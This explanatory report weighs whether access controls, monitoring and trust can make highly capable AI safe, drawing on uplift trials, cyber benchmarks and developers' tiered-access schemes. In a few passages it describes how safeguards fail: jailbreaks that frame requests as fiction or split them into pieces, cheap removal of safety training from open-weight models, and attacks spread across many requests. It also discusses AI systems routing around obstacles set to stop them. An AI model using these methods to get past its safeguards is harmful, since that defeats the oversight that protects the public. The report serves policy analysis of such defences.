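# Whether Access Controls and Trust Can Make AI Supercapability Safe

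## What does AI supercapability mean, and what is claimed about making it safe?

AI supercapability has no settled definition. Here it means artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability across many tasks and that people use to extend what they know and can do. In practice, the discussion concerns frontier models, which are general AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and their successors. Some developers and commentators hold that companies can release such systems responsibly if they give different users different levels of access, monitor use, keep improving the safeguards, and build mutual trust with users.

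Outperforming people is a property of a model, but whether the model extends what people can do depends on how they set it up and use it. The same model can help a programmer think through a design, or write the whole program while the programmer is elsewhere. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) separates collaboration from automation this way, and treats the difference as a matter of design and of the user's choice in each application. "Amplifier of human work" therefore describes a model's role, which can change without any change to the model.

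### Supercapability and superintelligence

The older term is superintelligence. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1966 of a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Both definitions concern only competence, but later writers often pictured an agent, a single system that improves itself and acts on the world to achieve its own goals. The working definition of supercapability requires neither mastery of every domain nor any goals.

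A US executive order of September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage and defined the new term to cover exactly what the old one did. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, Bello (2026) objects that a word covering every AI system can no longer mark the level at which closer checks should begin.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) offers the main alternative to the picture of a single agent. He describes advanced AI as a growing range of services, which are tasks that systems perform for clients. His standard example is translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job is still to translate text, and having plans for the future of the world would not help it do that. On this account, general intelligence is the service of developing new services,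 and many specialised systems could provide it together.

Drexler argues that AI can reach that point by automating AI research. Advances in AI gradually automate human tasks, and AI research consists of human tasks, so it will be automated too. This process doesn't require any single machine to rewrite itself. He sees a safety benefit in separating development from use. A company can train a system, freeze it, test it and release it to perform its task without further learning. He compares such a system to a human expert who, given a drug that blocks new memories, stops learning but still solves problems brilliantly.

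Drexler's report uses the word "supercapabilities" in a narrower argument, for capabilities that are "(merely) enormous by present standards", and contrasts them with what Bostrom calls "superpowers". An agent has a superpower, in Bostrom's sense, only if its abilities in some strategic field, such as hacking or economic production, substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. At most one agent can therefore hold a given superpower at a time, whereas any number of people could hold the same supercapability, in which case it would give none of them dominance. Drexler does not discuss access controls in that passage, but a company that reserves a supercapability for itself and a few approved users creates some of the asymmetry that a superpower requires, even if it remains far from Bostrom's threshold.

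Drexler does not present the services model as safe in itself. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents, and that services could help people build such agents or empower bad actors. He also expected that developers would, or readily could, build different kinds of services as substantially distinct systems, but a single large language model now translates, writes software and answers medical questions. This breadth makes it harder to argue that a system is safe because its abilities are confined to one task.

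### The amplifier idea

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, sees the gravest danger in AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing it, generality is how many kinds of task it can handle, and intelligence is how well it handles them. Aguirre treats these properties as separable, but full artificial general intelligence (AGI) combines all three. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his long essay *Keep the Future Human*, defines full AGI as a system that autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level.

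A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be better at it than any scientist, but it can do nothing else. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only within the limits of driving. A highly capable general assistant that only answers questions has the knowledge to cause harm, but a person has to act on its answers. A system that combined high capability, generality and autonomy could find its own way around obstacles in many fields, including obstacles that people had placed there to stop it. An amplifier of human work is supposed to lack autonomy, so that its abilities take effect only through a person.

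Aguirre calls the desirable kind of system Tool AI, which enhances human capabilities and supports human decisions. His definition includes "guaranteed control", so a system must meet that condition to count as a tool. The definition leaves open whether any particular frontier model does.

AI products have become more autonomous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the programming jobs they can handle alone. It estimates how many hours a skilled person would need for each job, then finds the longest jobs at which the model still succeeds about half the time. Bello reports that in May 2026, METR scored an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at tasks that take an expert about 17 hours, but warned that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. A person still chooses the goal for such a task, but may make few of the decisions that follow.

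OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) gives one version of the amplifier idea. It opens with "We create AI in order to empower people." It is mainly about what the company calls the capability overhang, the gap between what AI can do and the value most people get from it. OpenAI reports that a typical power user uses seven times as much of the models' computation as a typical user, and it wants the rest to catch up. It proposes wide access to tools that people can customise and use "in ways we didn't anticipate". The statement does not mention withholding anything from anyone. That openness fits poorly with checking each user's purpose, because a developer cannot list approved uses in advance when part of a product's value lies in unexpected ones.

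Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, accepts more limits. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) proposes systems that concentrate on particular domains, have restricted autonomy and remain "subordinate, controllable AI". His leading example is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 per cent of a set of notoriously hard published cases and doctors solved about 20 per cent at best. This is supercapability in a single field, which Suleyman argues is easier to contain because it is narrow. But he says he has met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with "a reassuring answer" to how anyone could guarantee that a self-improving superintelligence is safe.

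Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* comes closest to the full claim. It describes the layers of safeguards that organisations already use to constrain, validate and monitor models, and it holds the builders, not the model, responsible for trustworthy behaviour. Drexler restates his position in stronger terms in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he writes that "intelligence is a resource, not an entity" and argues that people can steer even superintelligent-level abilities through structured workflows. A sympathetic forum post, *how and why to read drexler on ai*, lists questions he leaves underexplored, including when people might still want agents and how economic power will concentrate.

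In 2019, Drexler addressed part of the question about agents. He argued that competition pushes people to hand fast tactical decisions to machines, but that strategic decisions reward quality over speed, so leaders can take a machine's advice and still make the decision themselves. The argument is plausible for a head of government weighing a treaty, but weaker for a company that wants software to earn money around the clock with little supervision. Drexler himself names "money-maximizers" as a particularly difficult case.

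### How developers control access

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer. There are therefore two very different ways to release a model.

With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can keep records, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and train them further, including to remove the model's refusals. The developer cannot see any of this or recall the copies. Tiered access, which gives users different capabilities of a model according to who they are and what they need it for, therefore depends on hosting. It also depends on security,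 since anyone who steals the weights can use the model without the service's restrictions.

Hosted models usually have more than one layer of protection. Developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. They may also add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these defences, for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction or splitting it into pieces that each look harmless. Classifiers also block some legitimate work, which is one reason to relax them for users the developer has checked. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are an example of this tiered approach to safeguards.

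Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use capabilities, which can be used for both protection and attack. A model that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, and both may type the same request. In Aguirre's broader example, an AI that could run a research hospital, by analysing patient data, following the literature and managing clinical trials, could also run a crime syndicate that hacks, impersonates and blackmails thousands of victims at once.

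AI supercapability poses three main dangers. Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with the AI's help. Misalignment is when an AI pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. Concentrated power is when whoever controls the most capable systems gains too much influence over everyone else. Access controls address misuse most directly. They do little about misalignment unless they also limit what the AI itself can access, and they can concentrate power further, because somebody has to decide who gets access.

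### The claim as five premises

No one developer sets out the whole argument that access controls and trust can make supercapability safe. Reconstructed from positions like those above, it rests on five premises:

1. Developers can sort users by how much trust they merit.
2. What developers withhold stays withheld long enough to matter.
3. The danger comes from users and not from the AI itself.
4. Controls improve as fast as capability does.
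5. The people who run the controls deserve trust and can show that they do.

To sort users, a developer has to infer their intentions from things it can check, such as identity, employer and stated purpose. Even a small error rate can matter when many people are approved. If a company approves a million people and 99.99 per cent of them are trustworthy, a hundred are not. That may be tolerable if each could only commit a minor fraud, but it may not be if one of them could start an epidemic.

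Drexler gives reasons to doubt that anyone can keep a capability contained for long. Many groups do AI research, and the resulting systems are software that people can train and run any number of times, so he expects more capability outside any "box" than inside it. He was writing about confining AI systems, but the reasoning applies equally to restricting access to them. The argument for gated release can still hold, because it needs only a useful head start, which is the time between a restricted release and the point when similar capability is available to anyone. Drexler describes how defenders might use that time to stage contests between simulated attackers and defenders, learn which protections hold by a wide margin, and install them before hostile groups acquire the same abilities.

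The argument depends most on the premise that danger comes from users. Drexler comes close to this premise when he suggests that problems about what AI systems might choose to do are "relatively tractable", which leaves the question of what people will choose to do with them. If he is wrong, vetting users is much less useful, because a misaligned system is still misaligned when a hospital with impeccable credentials runs it. Drexler's own list of risks includes separate services that interact and begin to behave like an agent, although nobody designed them to.

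He cites engineering history as his reason to expect controls to keep up. Small aircraft crashed before large ones did, and he argues that developers of advanced AI will likewise have studied the surprises and failures of weaker systems. But he warns that if existing computers turn out to be powerful enough for broadly superhuman performance once the right software arrives, change could be faster than anything in that history. Suleyman adds that people would have to contain a self-improving system "constantly, in perpetuity", and that less careful developers may move faster than others.

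Trust in the people who run the controls depends on both their conduct and the evidence for it. If a careful company cannot demonstrate its care, outsiders will find it hard to tell from a careless one. Bello points out that companies may use their most capable models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them, so outsiders cannot see the systems they most need to know about.

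The premises hold to different degrees, and strength in one can sometimes make up for weakness in another. For example, good monitoring can catch some of the people who should not have passed vetting. But better vetting cannot make up for an AI that is itself the source of danger.

### Two meanings of "safe"

The meaning of "safe" determines how strong each premise has to be. Suleyman's essay contains two standards. He asks how anyone can guarantee safety and how people can know that the technology will do "much more good than harm".

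Under the stricter standard, safe means that no catastrophe happens. A safeguard that works almost every time may fall well short of this, because small risks accumulate. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in fifty years would be about 39 per cent.

Under the looser standard, a release is acceptable if its risk is low enough to justify its benefit. In the simplest version, this means *B* > *p* × *L*, where *B* is the added benefit, *p* the added probability of catastrophe and *L* the loss if it occurs. Both additions are measured against what would happen without the release. If a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, withholding one's own prevents little harm and gives up little benefit. The formula doesn't account for who gains and who bears the risk, and the people exposed to a catastrophe include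 many who never used the system or agreed to its release. The standard also becomes stricter as the stakes rise, and for a loss as large as human extinction, *p* has to be so close to zero that the two standards require nearly the same thing.

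## How much does such AI add to what people can do, for good and for harm?

The case for gated release depends on how much people gain from a model and how much damage it could help some of them do. Researchers have measured the gains most closely in software, where every change to the code leaves a dated record. The evidence on harm comes from laboratory trials, written exercises and developers' tests, and most of it concerns biology and hacking.

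### More code, and somewhat more software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within twelve months. The measure was the pull request, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting it. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

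Some of that rise might have happened without AI. To estimate the tools' contribution, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was 1.46 times. But nobody assigned the tools at random, and productive developers may use more AI because they have more work to do. When the researchers treated AI's effect as a single step at adoption, two stricter methods gave estimates of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also regard the company, which paid for AI tools without usage limits, as close to a best case.

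The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, though reversals are a coarse measure of quality.

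An earlier generation of tools has been tested in randomised experiments. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three such experiments at companies, covering 4,867 developers, a random subset of whom got an assistant that suggests code as they type. Developers with the assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks than those without it, with a margin of error from roughly 6 to 46 per cent.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined how much of the extra code ends up in finished products. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work unattended, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of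 related changes. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by weak links. Code has to pass through review, integration and release before anyone can use it, and people still do much of that work at their old speed. The researchers express this with an elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. In the simplest version, with equal weights on the two inputs, the output of a stage is

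*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the code arriving from the stage before and *H* is the human effort available to deal with it. If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and an unlimited supply of code raises it only to 1.26. The equal weights are an illustration, but any version with so low an elasticity has a ceiling of this kind.

The company in He and colleagues' paper eased the constraint by having software do much of the code review. This kept the code moving but removed people from a step where they might have caught mistakes.

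Consumers may be a further bottleneck. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the researchers cannot tell which. Their data also leave out most enterprise software, which the developers in He and colleagues' study were building.

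Economists have proposed related explanations for work outside software. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate competence at tasks from coordination, the ability to work well with others. In their model, more competence raises output per worker but leaves the best size for a firm unchanged, while better coordination lets a firm grow larger before meetings and garbled handoffs cancel the benefit. They judge today's AI to be fairly poor at coordinating, which would help explain why rapid progress has changed the economy so little. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, stress the user's skill. They cite an experiment in which management consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to answer correctly on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. A person who could not have done the task alone may not notice that the AI has done it badly,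 a problem that also arises in the biology trials.

### Whole projects and early-stage drugs

The software studies measure people working with AI, while *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures what AI can finish alone. It uses 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, that took the original professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

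In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3 per cent for that model, a rise that few measures of economically useful work have matched in a year. The next best model listed scored about half as much.

The index covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork. It leaves out physical labour, projects that involve dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear. The model still fails on more than half of the projects. The evaluators can spot a failure by comparing it with the professional's version, but a client who had hired only the AI would have to find it without that comparison. The score therefore overstates the saving for anyone who cannot easily judge the work. It measures automation more than amplification, in the terms used earlier, because the person writes the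 brief and the model does the rest.

In medicine, AI has sped up some of the first steps towards a drug. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and designing a molecule that does so has taken specialists weeks or months per target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that two Claude models tried to design such molecules for 15 targets and succeeded on 14. Between 22 and 35 per cent of the individual designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 per cent typically in the field. A successful design still needs years of development before it could become a drug.

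### What uplift is and how trials measure it

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the AI than with the other means available. In discussions of misuse, the word has a narrower meaning. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it used "uplift" to mean information or advice that helps malicious actors cause serious harm and that they could not have found elsewhere, such as through a search engine.

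Researchers can measure uplift with a randomised trial in which one group gets the AI and the internet, the other gets the internet alone, and both attempt the same task. If a share *p*₁ of the first group succeeds and a share *p*₀ of the second, researchers can report the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ or the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀. The choice matters because a ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 40 to 80 per cent or from one in a million to two in a million.

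The comparison works only if the second group does not use AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this is hard to ensure in online studies, because anyone can open a free chatbot in another window. Such cheating would make the AI look less useful than it is. The guidelines also advise giving both groups the same interface, so that the benefits of a better interface are not credited to the model.

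*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Seventy-seven participants could use the leading AI models of the time, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on the network. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

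Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

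The researchers had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Fewer did, so the trial was too small and had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but better evidence that it did not greatly increase what these people could do.

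This was partly because the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, errors that novices would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos, unlike text, show how to handle cells.

### Larger effects on paper

Uplift looks much larger on computer-based tasks than at the laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a reported 4.16-fold gain in the odds of a right answer. On three of the four tests with expert scores, the assisted novices beat experts working without AI, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The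 models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

On one virus-design task, the group without AI scored slightly higher than the group with it. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect it supplied most of what the AI would have added, though they also left out part of this test's instructions by mistake. If they are right about the paper, uplift depends on the sources a person already has as well as on the model, and a good source can eliminate it.

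Newer models have been tested in smaller trials with more expert users. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the test report released with the model in April 2026, describes a trial that asked biologists with PhDs to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 kinds of error, any one of which would make the attempt fail. Twelve biologists using Mythos Preview without its safeguards averaged 4.3 errors, and ten using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than six biologists with only the internet, but no one produced a protocol that would have worked. Mythos Preview working without a biologist averaged 4.0 errors over five attempts.

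With groups this small, chance and changes in procedure can affect the results as much as the model does. In a previous trial, biologists using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using its successor, but they also had an extra day. Even small trials have been rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven leading developers to have reported a trial of this kind by July 2025.

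Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as a worst-case estimate. Their models date from mid-2025, and their participants had four hours of training in using AI. But the study supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Models' knowledge has continued to improve. On a written virology test where experts average 22 per cent, Opus 4.6 scored 48 per cent and Mythos Preview 57 per cent. How much that improvement helps with laboratory work is unknown. Hong and colleagues tested novices in a laboratory and Anthropic tested trained biologists on paper, so neither result shows how much AI helps a trained biologist in a laboratory.

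### Measurements of hacking ability

Most cybersecurity tests have no human comparison group, so they measure what a model can do, and uplift has to be inferred. Scores on these tests are clearly rising. Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms, Fable for general use and Mythos for restricted use, which its *System Card* (2026) for the September versions describes as differing in their safeguards. On CVE Rediscovery, a test named after the public catalogue of known software flaws, Anthropic reports 78.3 per cent for September's Mythos 5.1 and 89.6 per cent for November's Mythos 5.2. On CyScenarioBench, the score rose from 61.7 to 76.3 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 per cent on a test of the same name, but each company uses its own tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank the two companies' models.

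Such AI can also speed up attacks. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, for a known weakness in the core of Windows. Once a flaw is public, defenders try to install the fix before attackers can use the flaw, and an attacker with such a model could start attacking within an hour.

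These scores are a better guide to uplift than biology scores, because hacking happens entirely on computers. A hacker doesn't need laboratory skills or equipment to turn a correct answer into a result. A well-defended network is still harder to break into than a test system, because people monitor it and an attacker must get past several barriers.

### One capability, two results

The announcement of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives an example of a dual-use capability. Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was again the kind that carries gene therapies, and a company that develops such treatments supplied the unpublished candidates. Mythos-class models beat sophisticated systems built for protein work, without any specific training for the task. A researcher could use such predictions to design better treatments,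 and someone else could use the same skill to help design a dangerous virus. Both uses rely on the same kind of prediction, so removing the skill would remove both.

The work that follows the model's help differs between good and harmful uses. A drug designer needs safety tests, clinical trials and a manufacturer, while an attacker needs laboratory skill and a way to avoid detection. In software, a company that finds a flaw must write, review and release a fix, then persuade its customers to install it. An attacker needs only one exploit that works on one unpatched machine. The weak links that limit productivity can therefore hold back defenders more than attackers, so a model that is equally good at both jobs may not help both sides equally.

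### Averages and extremes

Productivity studies report averages, which are usually the right measure of benefits because millions of modest gains add up. Catastrophic harm, however, depends on a few people and a rare event. A hypothetical example shows how hard it is to estimate that harm from an average. Suppose 1,000 people would try to start an epidemic, each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI, and success would kill ten million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths. If AI multiplied each person's chance of success by 1.42, Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, the expected toll would rise by 42,000. The top of their range would add 162,000 deaths, and the bottom would subtract 26,000.

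One careful trial cannot establish even whether the effect is positive or negative. The example also assumes that a ratio from single laboratory tasks applies to an entire plot, which nobody has shown. A trial also cannot measure the one-in-100,000 figure, because it would need vast numbers of participants to attempt something no ethics board would allow.

The average gain from AI can conceal large differences between users. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output while the lightest gained nothing, although some of the heavy users may have reached high output without AI. If misuse follows the same pattern, skilled and persistent users are a better guide to the danger than typical novices. But in Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, the participants who used AI most were no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

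Applying the looser standard of safety, which weighs benefit against risk, requires measuring both in the same unit. The benefits are measured in pull requests, accepted projects and protein designs, and the harms in deaths that may never happen. Whether an AI meets the standard can therefore depend on how much benefit someone chooses to treat as equal to a given risk of death.

### The cost of withholding

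The argument for withholding the riskiest capabilities is strongest when the restriction is narrow. Anthropic reported from early data that Fable 5 answered without handing over to a weaker model in more than 95 per cent of sessions, and Fable 5.2 reached its 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index with its safeguards on. Most users therefore keep most of the benefit. Since the biology trials provide such imprecise evidence, there is good reason to begin cautiously, because a developer can later lift a needless restriction but nobody can undo an epidemic.

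Restricting access especially hampers a few fields, including medicine. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to a weaker model. The company had already reported that its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold using Mythos 5, so researchers without that access lose time.

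Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including one year of early design, and AI cuts the design time to a tenth. The drug arrives after 9.1 years, because the trials and manufacturing take as long as before. If it would save 10,000 lives a year, about 9,000 more people die when the AI is withheld. These numbers are again invented, but the loss is real whenever access would have brought a useful treatment sooner. It is easy to overlook because no one records those deaths as harm from an AI policy. Lost knowledge is even harder to count. Mythos 5 proposed a hypothesis about how a bacterial protein works, and a laboratory working independently on the same problem found evidence supporting it. Researchers without access to such a model may never think to test a comparable hypothesis in their own field.

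Security engineers face a similar loss when a filter misclassifies their repair work as an attack. They and the biologists lose the most when a capability is withheld from everyone, yet they are also the easiest users to vet, because many of them have employers, publications and professional records that a developer can check.

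## How does tiered access work?

Tiered access lets professionals such as engineers and biologists use their credentials to get past restrictions that apply to everyone else. Companies took several years to arrive at this arrangement.

### From staged release to structured access

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It immediately published the smallest of four versions, released larger ones in May and August, and shared the largest privately with a few research partners. In August, two Brown University researchers published their own model of the same size as the withheld version. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

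Staged release gives people time to prepare, but each stage is irreversible. In 2020, OpenAI instead offered GPT-3 as a hosted service. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, later called this approach structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes it as providing capabilities through an interface the developer controls, so that the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and withdraw access.

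### Whom to favour

Structured access gives a developer control without settling who should benefit from it. Differential access is a strategy for cybersecurity that answers this question in favour of defenders. It includes three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous:

- **Promote Access** suits weaker capabilities. The developer releases them widely, perhaps with open weights, and helps defenders adopt them.
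- **Manage Access** suits capabilities of moderate risk. The developer checks who its customers are and controls which functions each can use.
- **Deny by Default** suits the most dangerous capabilities. Only a few defenders get them, after close vetting and under continuous monitoring. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments do.

The choice also depends on the defender's maturity, meaning its ability to use a powerful tool securely, and on how much other people depend on its work. A large software supplier scores well on both, and a single repair there protects all its customers. Many people also depend on a small hospital, but it may have nobody who can run a hacking model safely, and a thief who broke into its network might get the model too. One solution is for the model's operator to attack the hospital's systems on request and report the weaknesses, so the hospital never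 has to use the model itself.

Even with perfect vetting, attackers may get similar abilities by using open-weight models, stealing a model or building their own. If they do, every defender the developer turned away is worse off than they would be under a looser policy.

### A proposal for three tiers

Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, want regulators to sort AI systems into tiers and developers to follow those tiers. The lowest tier, AI for Learning, contains small systems for teaching, which anyone may use anonymously and whose weights developers may publish. AI for Exploration is for research and business, and requires registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Full-Scale Frontier AI covers systems at or near the highest capability. Only vetted organisations could use these systems, through hosted or similarly controlled access that makes every use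 traceable to someone.

A regulator would assess each system on four scales: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The highest result decides:

*tier* = max(*t*_capability, *t*_autonomy, *t*_field, *t*_use)

The rule takes the maximum across the scales, not the average, so a good result on one scale cannot offset a bad one on another. A coding model with middling test scores can be placed in the top tier if it works for long periods with authority to act on outside systems. A developer can't move a frontier model to a lower tier by labelling it educational.

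The proposal is especially strict about models with published weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight Llama 2 model using less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain would give a system with removable safeguards the narrowest access its tier allows, or move it up a tier until its developer supplied better evidence. If safeguards are generally this easy to remove, the rule would affect many open-weight models.

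Toh and Jain also propose a limit, the Capability Boundary, above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access regime. They support tiered access but reject the idea that it could make every level of capability safe. The limit matters for supercapability because a developer that keeps improving its model could reach it even while the access rules were working as intended.

Current practice is looser than this scheme. On a plain reading, Claude Fable 5 belongs in the top tier, yet Anthropic sells it to the general public. Anthropic sorts the requests people send to the model instead of sorting whole systems the way Toh and Jain do.

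### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic's initial approach was closer to Deny by Default. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview only to the partners in Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. It said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguard classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the same abilities). When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user sees a notice. This happened in under 5 per cent of early sessions. Mythos 5 has some of the classifiers switched off, and Anthropic released it first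 to the Glasswing partners.

The classifiers cover more than the most dangerous requests. In cybersecurity, they screen for exploit writing and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network or moving from one compromised machine to the next. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic sent most requests to the older model at launch because it was no longer sure that blocking a short list of weapons questions was enough. The classifiers also cover distillation, which a competitor could use to copy Fable's abilities into a new model and release that model without safeguards.

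Sending a flagged request to an older model is less restrictive than refusing it, since a biology student with a homework question still gets a good answer. But an attacker also gets whatever help Opus 4.8 provides, so the classifiers withhold only the extra help the newer model would give. As Anthropic retires old models and more recent ones handle the flagged requests, everyone will probably get more help.

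Anthropic lifts the safeguards separately for each subject. Cybersecurity partners get the model without the cyber classifiers. For biology, Anthropic planned to enrol a small number of researchers from life science organisations and give them a model without the biology and chemistry restrictions but with those on hacking. This limits the damage from a mistake in vetting, since a dishonest virologist would not gain a hacking tool as well. However, someone who works in both fields, such as an engineer securing a laboratory's equipment, may need two approvals.

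Every customer gives up some privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that reaches it through other companies' platforms. It says it will use the records only for safety and not for training, will log each time an employee looks at them, and will delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. A classifier that reads one request at a time may miss an attack spread across fifty requests, and the stored records may let Anthropic find it later.

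Fable and Mythos cost the same per unit of text, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, so a customer cannot get Mythos by paying more. New partners join periodically, in consultation with the US government, and Anthropic said it would open a more systematic application process for security organisations. It kept the pairing of Fable and Mythos in its September and November updates, versions 5.1 and 5.2.

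### OpenAI's verified defenders

OpenAI noted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a defender or an attacker. It responded with a trusted access programme, which lifts some restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The rules still prohibited stealing data, making or spreading malicious software, and testing systems without permission. Security teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme.

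In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also added more tiers, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model with extra training for security work. This model could analyse a program for flaws without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

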